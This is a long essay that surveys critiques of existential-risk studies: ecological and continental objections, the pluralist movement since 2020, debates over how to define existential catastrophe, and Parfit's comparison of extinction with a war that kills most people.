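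Schuster and Woods also object to how the field uses the word "existential". For philosophers such as Simone de Beauvoir, existence means the life of a particular person who has a body and limited time, and who must decide how to live without any guarantee of being right. Bostrom hopes that technology will free us from many of these limits. Schuster and Woods conclude that for him "the greatest existential risk is to remain existential", meaning mortal and fallible. This overstates his view. He objects to ruling out posthuman life forever, but maxipok does not require anyone to become posthuman by a certain date.

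The claim that care needs mortality is also doubtful. Schuster and Woods quote the philosopher Hans Jonas's view that one can be responsible "only for the changeable and the perishable". But someone who lived for a thousand years could still have an accident, lose a friend or regret a choice. Longer lives would change people's worries, but people would probably still have many.

Jonas is more useful to their argument for his 1979 proposal that there ought always to be a world fit for human beings to live in, and human beings living in it. He thought people have this duty because they can take responsibility and must not let that ability disappear from the world. The duty does not extend to making the future perfect, ending all suffering or producing as many people as possible. This gives a strong reason to prevent extinction that requires neither transhumanism nor utilitarianism, and Jonas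 published it more than twenty years before Bostrom's first paper on the subject.

Researchers in the field have seldom drawn on such predecessors. Hecker (2018), in *Existential Risk and the Technological Understanding of Being*, points out that Martin Heidegger, Hannah Arendt and Günther Anders wrote about closely related dangers after the Second World War. He argues that neglecting these thinkers led researchers to believe they were almost alone in their concerns and to see the future as a "technological optimisation problem".

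Neither Schuster nor Woods wants to abandon the study of existential risk. In his essay for CAPAS, Schuster writes that Bostrom was certainly right to call for urgent study of these risks. On the podcast, they say their book concentrates on the founding model and that many people in the field now do policy work that has little to do with that model.

### Other species and the last man

Bostrom's definition doesn't mention animals or ecosystems. If they matter only because they help intelligent life survive and flourish, their value is instrumental. On that view, losing the bees would be a disaster if crops failed, but not if machines could pollinate the crops just as well. Ecological critics think other living things are also valuable in themselves.

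The philosopher Richard Routley, who later took the name Sylvan, devised a test for this in 1973. The last man on Earth has survived the collapse of the human world and knows that nobody will come after him. He spends his remaining days killing every animal and plant he can, painlessly if you like. He harms no human being, present or future. Most people still feel that he does something wrong, and if they are right, human interests can't be all that matters. The verdict on him depends on what one thinks is valuable for its own sake:

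| What is valuable for its own sake | What is lost when the last man kills everything |
|---|---|
| Only human beings | Nothing |
| Intelligent life of any origin | The chance that another intelligent species will evolve |
| All sentient beings | The animals' future lives, if those would have been good, but nothing when the plants die |
| Species and ecosystems | A great deal |

Ord's definition refers to humanity's long-term potential, which is already lost when the last man starts killing, so his acts can't be a further existential catastrophe. Bostrom's definition handles the case slightly better. If intelligence might evolve again, perhaps from apes or crows, the last man could be destroying the only remaining hope for it, but this still gives animals value only as possible ancestors of intelligent life. Cotton-Barratt and Ord define a catastrophe as a loss of expected value without specifying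 what has value, so their definition is compatible with any row of the table.

Greaves considers defining existential catastrophe as the loss of "intelligent and sentient life". She reasons that the loss would be much smaller if another species with the qualities that made humans special took over. She also thinks living on Earth has no moral importance in itself, because a flourishing settlement on another planet would do as well. Whyte and Viveiros de Castro would disagree with both points. For them, living beings belong to particular places and relationships, and a replacement with the same abilities would not have the same ties.

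Many people in the field do care about animals. Hecker associates existential-risk research with Peter Singer, among other prominent names, whose book *Animal Liberation* helped to start the modern animal movement, and effective altruists spend money on reducing the suffering of farmed animals. Bostrom also counts digital minds, so his concern extends beyond our species. But if only sentient beings matter, the last man wrongs the animals in a forest he destroys and does nothing wrong to the forest itself. If most wild animals live short lives full of hunger and pain, as some effective altruists believe, killing them might even be good for them. Ecological critics will find that conclusion appalling, because they disagree about whether a species or a forest has value beyond the experiences of the individuals in it.

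One could also avoid this question by saying that the fault may lie in the last man's character. Someone who wrecks everything around him for no reason is cruel or contemptuous, even if nothing of value is lost. This explains the intuition about pointless destruction quite well, but it works less well if he has a reason, such as burning the last redwoods to keep warm for another week. Anyone who still thinks the trees should count in his decision probably believes they have value of their own.

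A definition of existential risk doesn't need to include everything that matters, but leaving out nonhumans is a more serious problem when people decide what a safe future should contain. Andrea Owe and Seth Baum, who study catastrophic risk themselves, reviewed academic research, statements of principles and several AI projects in *Moral Consideration of Nonhumans in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). They found limited and inconsistent attention to nonhumans. The main exception was research on the moral status of AI itself. They argue that people should value other species for their own sake when they design and govern AI.

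Schuster and Woods make a similar point about "value alignment", the attempt to give AI systems human values. Humans have never aligned their own values with the interests of animals. An AI that adopted our present values could therefore go on treating chickens and rainforests as we do, with far greater power. Any plan that aims only at obedience to human wishes has this gap. It would be hard to fill, because somebody would have to decide how much weight to give animals' interests, and people who agree that those interests matter disagree widely about how much.

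### Disagreements among the critics

These writers don't form a single school. Schuster and Woods defend care as a basic part of existence, but Colebrook suspects that care also excludes, because it favors beings who have a "world" to care about over animals and stones. Schuster and Woods also discuss the philosopher Ray Brassier, who is on the political left and wants to use technology to remake human beings. He sees no good reason to accept birth, suffering and death as facts that nobody may change. Schuster and Woods reply that such powers could end up beyond anyone's control, which is close to what Bostrom says about superintelligence.

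They also disagree about time. Jonas thought human beings should exist in all future ages. Schuster and Woods point out that extinction will come eventually. They suggest that people plan for an arbitrary, middling period, such as 100,000 years, and learn to think about the end without denying it. A longtermist could agree to 100,000 years and still have a very large future to protect.

Fear is another point of dispute. Whyte doesn't want Indigenous peoples to dread climate change as a coming crisis, when they have been living in one for so long. Schuster calls for "anti-apocalyptic" methods. Danowski and Viveiros de Castro, however, defend fear in an interview with Cavalletti, *The end of a world is not the end of all*. They side with Anders and Jonas, who believed fear can protect people from what they fear, and they don't want to leave such a powerful emotion to the far right.

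These critics also disagree about what caused the danger. Schuster and Woods put much of the blame on capitalism, while Whyte puts it on colonialism. Danowski and Viveiros de Castro call sustainable capitalism a "conceptual hypocrisy" and want people to slow down. According to Peterson, however, they accept that Soviet-style communism might have done similar damage to the planet. They think the deeper problem is how modern people understand themselves. They call these people "Humans" and contrast them with "Terrans", who know that they belong to the Earth. Peterson doubts that dividing people into two kinds is the best way to overcome the division between humans and nature.

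Whyte would probably also worry about Cavalletti's claim that the Amerindians come from the near future "to save us from our nefarious mythologies". Whyte criticizes non-Indigenous allies who make themselves the heroes who will save Indigenous peoples. Cavalletti reverses the roles, but this still casts Amerindians as saviors in somebody else's story. Danowski and Viveiros de Castro are more careful. They say that Amerindians offer an example rather than a model, because others have to copy a model but can follow an example in their own way.

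## The pluralist position inside the field since 2020

Some researchers inside the field accept much of this criticism but still want to study human extinction and global collapse. These pluralists disagree among themselves about strong longtermism, and they don't want to expel anyone who believes in it. They object to making one definition, one moral theory or one method a condition of taking part.

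### Three waves of research

Beard and Torres (2024) divide the field's work into three "waves", distinguished by their definitions, values, methods and ways of classifying risks. Their history, *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, first appeared in 2020.

| | First wave | Second wave | Third wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Early 2000s | After 2009 | Late 2010s |
| Values | Transhumanism, total utilitarianism | Effective altruism, longtermism | No shared moral theory |
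| What an existential catastrophe destroys | The chance of reaching technological maturity | Much of the future's expected value | Often just "humanity" or "civilization", loosely defined |
| Typical method | Trace each hazard from its cause to the disaster | Estimate probabilities and rank causes | Study how hazards, vulnerability and exposure combine |

Beard and Torres use the work of the lawyer and researcher Karin Kuhlemann as a good example of third-wave thinking. Kuhlemann complains that the field prefers "sexy" risks, such as an asteroid impact or a hostile superintelligence. These strike suddenly, fit into one discipline and often appeal to pride in human ingenuity. "Unsexy" risks, such as soil erosion, overfishing and water shortages, build up slowly, cross many disciplines and come from ordinary activities like earning a living. A field that attracts people who love technology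 may well neglect them. But slow damage gives people more time to respond, which is one reason to think it less likely to end in extinction.

The waves overlap a good deal, so the account works better as a description of three research styles than as a sequence of periods. Seth Baum and Itsuki Handoh published a paper with third-wave ideas in 2014, when effective altruism was still bringing new people into the field. Beard and Torres say that many scholars have moved between waves without noticing much change in their thinking, and that no wave has replaced another. At the time of writing, they thought effective altruists with longtermist views might still be a majority. Beard and Torres place themselves in the third wave but, to their credit, don't present it as the winner.

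### The 2023 statement and what pluralists want

In May 2023, Bostrom's institute in Oxford and the Cambridge center held a four-day workshop on pluralism. That August, Gideon Futerman of Oxford and colleagues (2023) released the resulting *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies*, which Futerman coordinated and mainly wrote. The 18 signers included Beard, Thorstad, the directors of Heidelberg's CAPAS center and Stanford's existential-risk program, and Anders Sandberg, a senior researcher at Bostrom's institute.

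The signers argue that the evidence about many existential risks is too thin to show that any single approach is right, so the field should support several. They also expect disagreement to produce ideas that nobody would have reached alone. Their political argument is that people with different values can back the same policy, as when a longtermist and a hospital nurse both support monitoring wastewater for new pathogens. Finally, they argue that nobody can be sure which moral theory is correct, and many of them think justice requires the field to consider more than one.

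The signers want several definitions of existential risk to remain in use. Some definitions cover extinction and social collapse, while others cover the permanent loss of humanity's potential or of much expected value. Still others include threats to particular communities and their worlds, which Bostrom's definition leaves out.

This freedom creates practical problems. Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025), in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, found authors using "existential risk" in unrelated contexts, including a patient's illness. They recommend "global catastrophic risk" as the name for the field's subject because it is much easier to search for. Researchers can use several definitions if each author states which one they mean, but a probability estimate without a stated definition is nearly useless.

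Pluralists also want methods and people from disaster studies, anthropology, archaeology, sociology and peace research. An archaeologist who studies how past societies collapsed may notice things that a philosopher or a computer scientist would miss. Futerman and colleagues add that the field should include people it doesn't usually treat as experts, and more people from outside the United States and northern Europe.

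The Cambridge center (CSER) published a second statement on that theme, *Essential Principles for Long-Term Survival*. CSER (2024) recalls that eminent academics once predicted famines that would kill hundreds of millions of people, and that others warned of humanity's "degeneration". The campaigns that followed badly harmed people whom officials thought unfit to decide whether to have children. Those who were harmed by such mistakes, or who would suffer first in a new disaster, therefore have knowledge that the experts need. Scientists would still identify and measure threats, but everyone would have a say in the response, much as Cremer and Kemp propose.

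Ord and Tallinn, who defend the founding framework, and Kemp, who criticizes it, all signed these principles. The two sides evidently agree on more than their disputes suggest. Agreement was easier because the principles don't set how much money should go to AI and how much to climate change.

Finally, pluralists ask researchers to state their values openly. Effective altruists usually rank causes by importance, neglectedness and tractability, and Beard and Torres object that judging "importance" involves an unstated moral judgment. They describe three alternative criteria: how many people and generations a risk affects, how soon it will arrive, and how hard it will be to avoid facing it. On these criteria they rank climate change above self-replicating nanobots. But the criteria still require a moral judgment about whether to count people who may never be born. They also don't settle the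 dispute over AI, because someone who expects superintelligence within ten years could use them to put AI first.

### The Cambridge books and the futures exercise

The Cambridge center has published two large collections in this spirit. *The Era of Global Risk* (2023) grew partly out of a 2020 conference, and its contributors include NASA's planetary defense officer and the director of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Beard's *Afterword* (2023) explains how the chapters fit together. One chapter argues that global injustice contributes to global risk, and another that a more diverse field would be safer as well as fairer. A chapter on volcanoes and asteroids argues that much of the danger from "natural" hazards comes from what people have built and where they built it. The second collection, Beard and Hobson's anthology, appeared in September 2024 and includes Cremer and Kemp's paper,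 whose call to abandon the techno-utopian approach goes further than the pluralist statement.

In *Exploring Futures for the Science of Global Risk*, Beard, Cooke and colleagues (2023) also applied a method for imagining alternative futures to the field itself. They believe nobody had done this before, although the field often recommends such methods to others. The 14 authors include researchers from Cambridge, Oxford, University College London and the Australian National University, as well as staff of the Red Cross federation and a philanthropic organization.

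Their method, ParEvo, works like a branching story. Davies, Beard and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling the Participatory Exploration of Alternative Futures With ParEvo*, describe the steps:

1. A facilitator writes an opening paragraph.
2. Each participant anonymously adds a paragraph about what happens next.
3. Everyone reads the additions, picks one and continues it.
4. After several rounds, the stories that nobody continued have died out.
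5. Participants say which surviving stories are most and least likely, and which are most and least desirable.

Davies and colleagues report on two exercises that the Cambridge center ran, each with eight rounds and about ten participants. In both, at least one surviving story was the best future to some participants and the worst to others. If ten people who chose to work together disagree that much, the whole field is unlikely to agree on a single picture of success.

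Beard and colleagues concluded that the field needs ways to resolve conflicts, better plans for what its researchers should do when a global disaster threatens, and a clearer idea of its goals and how to measure progress towards them. These conclusions are sensible, although a small group writing stories can't predict the future. The last is awkward for pluralists, since people with different goals will measure progress differently.

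### A different question about climate change

Climate research shows how a broader approach can change both the question and the answer. In a 2017 paper, Xu and Ramanathan defined the danger by temperature, classing warming above 3 °C as catastrophic and warming above 5 °C as worse still. A researcher who starts from this definition will try to estimate how likely the world is to cross each threshold.

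Richards and colleagues (2021) asked how warming could lead to a global catastrophe. They reviewed the literature, according to Jehn and colleagues, and turned it into a set of feedback loops, in which one kind of harm makes another worse. For example, a failed harvest might cause unrest that keeps farmers from planting, which would make the next harvest smaller. Richards and colleagues concluded that food insecurity was the most worrying route to catastrophe.

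The temperature approach and the study of feedback loops both support cutting emissions, but the study also supports other measures, such as storing more food and keeping international trade open when harvests fail. These measures would also help after a volcanic eruption or a nuclear war. However, a map of feedback loops doesn't show how likely the catastrophe is, so a donor can't use it to choose between food storage and work on engineered pathogens. Because Richards and colleagues worked from published research, their study meets the pluralists' demand for new methods better than the demand that affected people take part.

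In *Polycrisis Core Model*, Homer-Dixon, Lawrence and colleagues (2025) treat the world's ecological, technological and social systems as one large system, rather than starting from any one hazard, and ask what state it might be in by 2040. They find three probable outcomes, two of them worse for human well-being than the present and one much better. Ord's one-in-six estimate covers only the chance of existential catastrophe over a century, so neither result can be used to correct the other.

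### How much the field has changed

The field's topics have broadened more than its membership. Jehn and colleagues searched a database for documents that mention global catastrophic or existential risk and found 3,437. They grouped these by shared references, dropped the groups that had little to do with the subject, and reviewed the remaining 1,105. The literature grew from about ten documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. Until 2010, most of it dealt with basic concepts and governance. Since then, researchers have spread across ten clusters, including climate change, pandemics and, from 2015, food security.

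AI is the largest topic, with about a quarter of the publications in a typical year, and most of the other clusters discuss it too. Jehn and colleagues say that attention to AI has intensified over time, but they find that the clusters' shares have stayed fairly similar since 2010. The number of AI papers has clearly grown, but the evidence that their share has grown is weaker. The data end in mid-2024 and leave out any paper on AI safety that uses neither search term, which probably makes AI look smaller than it is. The search also misses work on collapse that uses other words for it. Nuclear war has no cluster of its own, and few of the papers are about the collapse of ecosystems.

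The field's citations have changed less than its topics. Bostrom's 2002 paper, the 2008 book he co-edited and Ord's *The Precipice* are still the most prominent works by citations and the database's relevance score. Researchers in most of the newer clusters refer to the founding texts, probably for their definitions. About 75% of authors are men, judging by first names, as are all ten of the most prolific. Authors in the United States and Britain produce around 60% of the publications. Jehn signed the pluralist statement and Kemp is a co-author, so they had an interest in finding a lack of diversity, but they published their data and code for anyone to check.

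The field still has no journal of its own, and its regular conferences take place almost entirely in Britain and the United States, but there are some signs of wider interest. The University of Southampton organized the *Hybrid Workshop on Human Extinction* (2025), the second event in a series, with the Université de Lorraine in France. Philosophers there were to discuss why extinction would be bad and what we should give up to prevent it. The organizers treated a question as open that the founding framework had claimed to answer.

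Teaching has changed too. The University of Cambridge is accepting applications for a master's degree in global risk and resilience that starts in October 2027. Students learn to evaluate research on catastrophic risk from different ethical perspectives and study the pitfalls of irresponsible research. This is close to what the pluralists asked for, but one degree at one of the field's oldest centers is a modest change. Bostrom's institute, the other host of the 2023 workshop, closed in 2024.

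Outside the universities, the evidence of pluralist influence is mixed. According to Future Earth's *Global Catastrophic Risk Threatens Earth’s Stability, New Report Warns* (2025), leading environmental scientists wrote parts of that year's *Global Catastrophic Risks Report*, covering the stability of the Earth system and ecological collapse. In *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review from the Cambridge center, Sundaram and Mani (2025) thank staff of the UN's disaster-risk office and the International Science Council for their help. But when the US Congress required an assessment of catastrophic risks, the research organization RAND covered six hazards that would have been familiar to first-wave researchers: AI, asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes.

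### Priorities and weak work

When Futerman posted the statement on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter dismissed it as "applause-lighting", or praising something that nobody opposes. The commenter wanted lists of which approaches deserve more attention and which should stay on the margins. A second commenter thought that by "diversity" the signers meant more left-wing environmentalism, and pointed out that they were not asking for more supporters of Donald Trump.

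Futerman answered that the signers wanted many methods, with effective altruists as one part of a wider field, and that their names didn't suggest a left-wing takeover. The list of signers supports this, but most of the disciplines the statement describes as neglected are social sciences, and it doesn't mention political conservatives among the missing perspectives. Another commenter, who knew the Cambridge center well, added that its best-known dissenters hold views that most of their colleagues there reject and crowd out quieter voices. Futerman agreed that this was a real tension and hoped that spreading funding decisions among more people would help.

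The objection about priorities is more serious. Futerman and colleagues admit that pluralism will cause more conflict and make it harder for the field to agree quickly on what matters most. To somebody who expects dangerous AI within a few years, the delay could seem disastrous. The pluralists reply that quick agreement is also dangerous when there is little evidence, because everybody may agree on the wrong thing.

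Both sides have a point, and which is right depends partly on what the field is for. In *Seven Questions for Existential Risk Studies*, Sundaram, Maas and Beard (2022) wrote that the field had to decide how to define itself as a community, a science and a project for change. Scientists can leave a disagreement open for decades, but people who want to change policy this year have to choose. Even a funder who backs five approaches must decide how much each one gets.

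Hasok Chang, who defends pluralism in science generally, has also faced the objection that it lets in weak work. According to *Rationally warranted promise* (2025), he replies that pluralism is about how many approaches a field should have room for, and that which ones to include is a separate question. The paper suggests setting a minimum standard of promise and welcoming every idea that meets it.

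This reply is good but incomplete, because someone still has to decide which work to include. Pluralists can insist on sound evidence and open reasoning without requiring a particular moral theory, and under the Cambridge principles peer review is essential for identifying and measuring new threats. In most disciplines, the editors of specialist journals do much of the selection. Existential-risk studies has no such journal, so a paper on either famine or extinction may go to reviewers who know nothing about the other subject.

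## Can existential risk be defined without a vision of utopia?

The pluralists accept several definitions of existential risk, provided that each author states which one they mean. Cremer and Kemp have a deeper worry that the standard definitions all depend on some idea of the best possible future, even when the wording looks neutral. This is clearest in Bostrom's 2013 typology, because he measures every kind of failure against technological maturity.

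### A billion good years

Cremer and Kemp ask readers to compare two futures. In one, a nuclear war kills everyone fairly soon. In the other, people live sustainably and as equals for the next billion years but make no major technological progress. Both futures are existential catastrophes under Bostrom's typology, since humanity never reaches technological maturity in either.

Eight billion people living 80-year lives would add up to 10¹⁷ lives over a billion years, a tiny fraction of the 10⁵² that Bostrom gives for a mature civilization. But few people judge a society by how far it falls short of the largest population physics allows, and many would be delighted to learn that their descendants had a billion good years ahead of them.

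Two futures can belong to the same category of the typology without being morally equivalent, though Cremer and Kemp write as if they couldn't. A total utilitarian would much prefer the billion years to the war. But maxipok ignores the difference. Suppose humanity could either give up new technology forever and live well for a billion years, or take a gamble with a 90% chance of killing everyone and a 10% chance of a flourishing, technologically mature civilization. Maxipok favors the gamble, because the quiet future has no chance of an "OK outcome" in Bostrom's sense and the gamble has a 10% chance. Bostrom calls maxipok a rule of thumb, and no real society could bind its descendants for a billion years. Still, most people would want a definition of catastrophe that didn't lead to that choice.

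In his essay for CAPAS, Schuster observes that under Bostrom's earlier wording, any social or political tendency that stops intelligence from advancing towards techno-utopian ends should count as an existential risk. A movement for a permanently low-technology society would then be classed as an existential risk alongside an asteroid impact. A temporary pause in technological development would not qualify, because the definition requires a permanent loss.

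Cotton-Barratt and Ord, who are sympathetic to Bostrom, noticed a related oddity in how he compares the future with the most optimistic potential, which makes missing a huge improvement a catastrophe. They would rather call such improvements "existential eucatastrophes", after Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale. Greaves suggests how this could help with the quiet future. Founding the first self-sufficient settlement on another planet is an event that could be a eucatastrophe, but never founding one needn't be called a catastrophe, because it isn't an event.

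### Objections to the neutral definitions

Ord's definition and the one based on expected value leave out technological maturity. Cotton-Barratt and Ord say that "value" means whatever we care about. Ord chose not to specify how the set of possible futures determines humanity's potential. A commenter in the forum thread *How would you define "existential risk"?* notes that this leaves open whether staying on Earth forever would be a catastrophe.

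Cremer and Kemp reply that Ord's examples reintroduce the techno-utopian vision. In the last chapter of *The Precipice*, he writes admiringly about transhumanism and the settlement of space. He also lists unrecovered collapse as an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp take this to mean a permanent return to life without agriculture, and they say he never explains why farming, cities or writing should bring us closer to our potential. Someone who cares most about freedom or equality might not find a future of foragers abhorrent.

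Ord can give a fairly good answer. Foragers can't deflect an asteroid, so a permanent collapse would probably bring extinction forward, and one can regret that without wanting humanity to settle space. This makes collapse bad as a cause of extinction, but it doesn't show that collapse would be an existential catastrophe if the foragers were safe.

Another objection is that neutral words can hide a researcher's values, sometimes even from the researcher. Bostrom says openly that he has technological maturity in mind, so readers who don't share that ideal know what to reject. But a transhumanist and a monk can agree to the same sentence about "potential" and mean opposite things by the word. Some effective altruists also criticize the field's vocabulary, though for a different reason. The forum post *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions* argues that ideas that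 began as rules of thumb became fixed in the field's terms and now draw people away from calculating expected value. Cremer and Kemp distrust such calculations, while the post presumably favors more of them, but both consider the terms biased.

The definitions are also vague. Cremer and Kemp ask how much potential or value has to be lost, how certain it must be that the loss is permanent, and how probable a catastrophe must be before anyone treats it as a serious risk. Suppose extreme climate change permanently cut the number of people Earth can support by 60%, without making humanity die out any sooner. If value is proportional to population, this would be an existential catastrophe if the threshold is losing half the future's value, but not if it is losing 90%. Greaves considers either threshold reasonable and thinks the vagueness is appropriate because the concept itself is vague.

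Researchers can largely fix this problem by stating their threshold, as long as they remember that losses just below it matter too.

### The circle in the Long Reflection

Cremer and Kemp's most important objection is to the order of Ord's plan, in which humanity first reaches existential security and then works out its potential during the Long Reflection. Existential security means that existential risk is low, and existential risk means danger to humanity's potential. So humanity would have to know what its potential is before it could tell whether it was safe enough to begin the Long Reflection.

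Cremer and Kemp themselves mention a reasonable reply. Almost nobody wants to live through a nuclear winter, and an asteroid strike could remove many plausibly good futures at once. People can recognize these dangers without deciding which future is best, much as a surgeon can save a patient's life without asking what she will do with it. The circularity therefore does little harm when the risk is extinction.

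Existential risk is hard to define without a vision of utopia when every available choice rules something out. A surgeon who can save either a patient's hand or her eyesight needs to know whether the patient is a pianist or a painter. Similarly, a permanent ban on advanced AI would rule out a civilization of digital minds, while building such AI might rule out the quiet life on Earth that others want. A transhumanist sees slow technological progress as a threat to our potential, while someone else sees fast progress as the threat. The principle of keeping options open can't settle this disagreement, because the two sides want to keep different options open.

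Ord counts an inescapable dystopia as an existential catastrophe, so he doesn't want to keep every option open. Identifying a dystopia requires some judgment about what makes a society bad, and that judgment has to come before the Long Reflection. Humanity could make provisional judgments and revise them later, which seems to be the best way to rescue Ord's plan, but it would then be choosing among values during the dangerous period that he hoped to get through first.

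### Extinction only

The simplest alternative is to study only human extinction. Cremer and Kemp expect some scholars to prefer this, and ÓhÉigeartaigh does something similar by reviewing the causes of human extinction and treating existential risk as a related but separate term. Extinction has the great advantage of being a concept everyone understands. Scientists can also study the survival of *Homo sapiens* without agreeing on what makes a future desirable.

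Defining existential risk as the risk of extinction alone leaves out some of the worst futures. Cotton-Barratt and Ord imagine a totalitarian regime that takes over the world and uses mass surveillance to make rebellion impossible. After thousands of years, a supervolcano erupts, harvests fail for decades and everyone dies. Under the extinction-only definition, the catastrophe was the eruption, but Cotton-Barratt and Ord think most of the damage happened when the regime took power.

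The term "extinction" is also ambiguous. In *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, Torres (2015) describes humans slowly evolving into a wiser and kinder species as "good extinction". In Torres's example of "bad extinction", somebody uploads a religious extremist's mind to a computer, where it copies itself. The copies become superintelligent, kill all humans, then settle the cosmos and live happily. Under a transhumanist account of potential, this is not an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition, because intelligent life from Earth is thriving. But Bostrom regards such a takeover as an existential risk, so he must either deny that this future is "desirable" or amend the definition.

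Torres's tentative solution was to ask what happens to the people alive now, or to any future population we care about. This gives the expected answer in both cases, but only by making the definition depend on whom "we" care about. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, argues more generally that what we mean by humanity often depends on what we value about human beings. A reasoning machine might carry humanity on if we value reason, but not if we value a particular biological family. Some futurists, as Torres (2025) notes in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, count our successors as human only if their moral status is comparable to ours, and that requirement is itself a moral judgment.

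### Greaves and the loss of expected value

Greaves doesn't try to keep values out. People discuss existential catastrophes because they would be so bad, and Greaves therefore uses the badness of early extinction as a measure for other disasters. In simplified form, an event C is an existential catastrophe if

E(V) − E(V if C) > α × [E(V) − E(V if X)]

E(V) is the expected value of the future before the event, X is the immediate and painless extinction of humanity, and α is a large fraction such as 0.9. If the expected value is 100 units and extinction would reduce it to zero, then with α at 0.9 an event qualifies when it lowers the expected value by more than 90 units.

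Like Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition, this one covers a totalitarian takeover that leaves people a slight chance of escape. Ord considers reading "potential" as the best future that is still possible. The takeover would not qualify on that reading, because a free and splendid future would remain possible. Greaves concludes that "potential", properly understood, amounts to expected value.

Greaves takes "if C" to concern what an event would cause, rather than what it would be evidence of. Another of Greaves's cases shows why this matters. A dictatorship has used AI to make itself permanent, but only its inner circle knows. When everyone else finds out years later, their estimate of the future's value collapses. If the formula counted evidence, the discovery would be the catastrophe. On Greaves's reading the catastrophe was the takeover, because finding out about the dictatorship doesn't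 make it permanent.

The formula works only for people who think early extinction would be enormously bad. If someone expects the future to contain as much suffering as happiness, extinction would mean no loss of value. The right-hand side is then zero, and any event that makes the future even slightly worse is an existential catastrophe. Such people may well fear a permanent tyranny as much as anyone. Greaves accepts that they need a different measure and leaves open what it should be.

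Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggested to Greaves that a purely descriptive definition might have advantages, for example in scientific settings that discourage talk of values. Greaves is unconvinced, and points out that among existing definitions only those based on extinction are purely descriptive. One can add descriptive conditions to the others, such as requiring the loss to be permanent, but people choose those conditions based on which disasters they already think matter.

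### Four futures compared

The table applies the main definitions to four futures. In the first, everyone dies this century and leaves no successors. In the second, people farm peacefully and live well for a billion years without new technology. In the third, a world government that nobody can overthrow keeps almost everyone miserable. In the fourth, happy and intelligent digital minds replace human beings.

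| An existential catastrophe is... | Extinction | Stable agrarian world | Permanent tyranny | Replacement by posthumans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the end of *Homo sapiens* | Yes | No | No | Yes, even if everyone consented |
| the early end of intelligent, sentient life from Earth | Yes | No | No | No, if the digital minds are sentient |
| early extinction or the lasting loss of desirable development (Bostrom, 2013) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, if their development is desirable |
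| the destruction of humanity's long-term potential (Ord) | Yes | Left open | Yes | Depends on whether they count as humanity's descendants |
| the loss of a large fraction of expected value | Yes, if the future would have been good | Depends on what has value | Yes, if a much better future was likely | Depends on the value of their lives and of ours |

The definitions agree about extinction, except when applied by people who expect little good from the future. Every definition that includes permanent tyranny or leaves open whether the agrarian world counts requires a value judgment. Ord's entry in the last column is based on his own explanation of the term. According to the forum post *Are existential risks just about humanity?*, he means to include humanity's descendants and does not intend to exclude the value of animals or the environment.

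Torres has also tentatively suggested that the best definition depends on the audience. "Human extinction or civilizational collapse" would suit the general public, and a loss of expected value might suit scholars. Changing the definition this way is sensible in a lecture but risky when giving estimates of the risk, because a member of the public who hears "extinction or collapse" will misunderstand an estimate that also includes a pleasant world without new technology.

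### Agreement about terrible futures

The best defense of the broader definitions is that they need only a view of what would be terrible, and people agree about that far more often than they agree about what would be ideal. A country can outlaw torture without deciding what the best life is. Likewise, people can agree that extinction would be wrong while giving different reasons. Finneron-Burns points to the suffering and trauma it could cause, while a longtermist points mainly to the lives that would never begin. Cremer and Kemp even suggest that specifying the dystopias most moral theories reject would be an easier first step than agreeing on humanity's potential.

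This is a good answer to the charge that nobody can define existential risk without first choosing an ideal future, but it also limits what the field can claim. The agreement covers extinction and a miserable, permanent tyranny. It doesn't cover the stable agrarian world, and it may not cover an autocracy that feeds and entertains everyone but can never be voted out. Researchers who count such cases as existential risks can't justify doing so by appealing to the consensus about nuclear winter.

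*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes recoverable catastrophe, irreversible collapse, permanent human disempowerment and extinction, so that evidence of serious harm from AI isn't mistaken for evidence that AI will end humanity. Estimating these outcomes separately would keep the differences between them visible and let readers leave out of the total any they don't consider existential. Somebody would still have to decide how much control people must lose to count as "disempowered", but that decision would be explicit.

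Under Cremer and Kemp's division between science and ethics, only the study of which societies are good could justify calling something an existential risk. People may never agree on which societies are best, so the term could remain unsettled indefinitely. Cremer and Kemp can accept that, because scientists could still study catastrophes and extinction in the meantime. People who fear a permanent dictatorship more than an asteroid have less reason to wait, and will want a working definition of dystopia long before philosophers agree on one.

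## How much worse is extinction than a catastrophe that kills billions?

The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, asked readers to compare three outcomes:

1. Peace.
2. A nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population.
3. A nuclear war that kills everyone.

Parfit thought a war that killed 99% of people would be worse than peace, and that extinction would be worse still. He asked which difference was greater. With eight billion people alive, the war would kill 7.92 billion, and extinction would kill 80 million more. If only deaths count, the difference between peace and the war is therefore 99 times as large. Parfit predicted that most people would think it the greater difference, but he believed the difference between the war and extinction was "very much greater".

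His reason was how long civilization could last. It began a few thousand years ago, and Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years. If that whole span were a single day, civilization so far would take up less than a second. The descendants of those who survived the 99% war could still live through the rest of that span.

Parfit expected classical utilitarians to agree with him because extinction would prevent so much future happiness. He thought people who care little about the sum of happiness could agree too, if they value science, art and progress towards a just world, since the greatest achievements probably lie ahead. He had particular hopes for non-religious ethics, which he thought many people had studied systematically only since about 1960.

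### The "mere ripples" remark

Bostrom applied the same perspective to history in a 2002 paper, calling past disasters "mere ripples" because, in his view, they had not significantly changed the total amount of human suffering or happiness, or decided the fate of the species. In the same sentence he called them tragic for the people immediately affected, and elsewhere in the paper he counted the annihilation of several American Indian nations as terminal for those nations.

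Torres, who fears that longtermism could be used to excuse atrocities, used the phrase in the title of a short book, *Were the Great Tragedies of History “Mere Ripples”?*. A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Response to Torres' The Case Against Longtermism*, accepts many of the criticisms of Bostrom but denies that they succeed against newer accounts such as Ord's. Parfit's comparison doesn't require anyone to call mass death small, because someone can think extinction is a thousand times worse than the 99% war and still think the war would be the worst thing that had ever happened.

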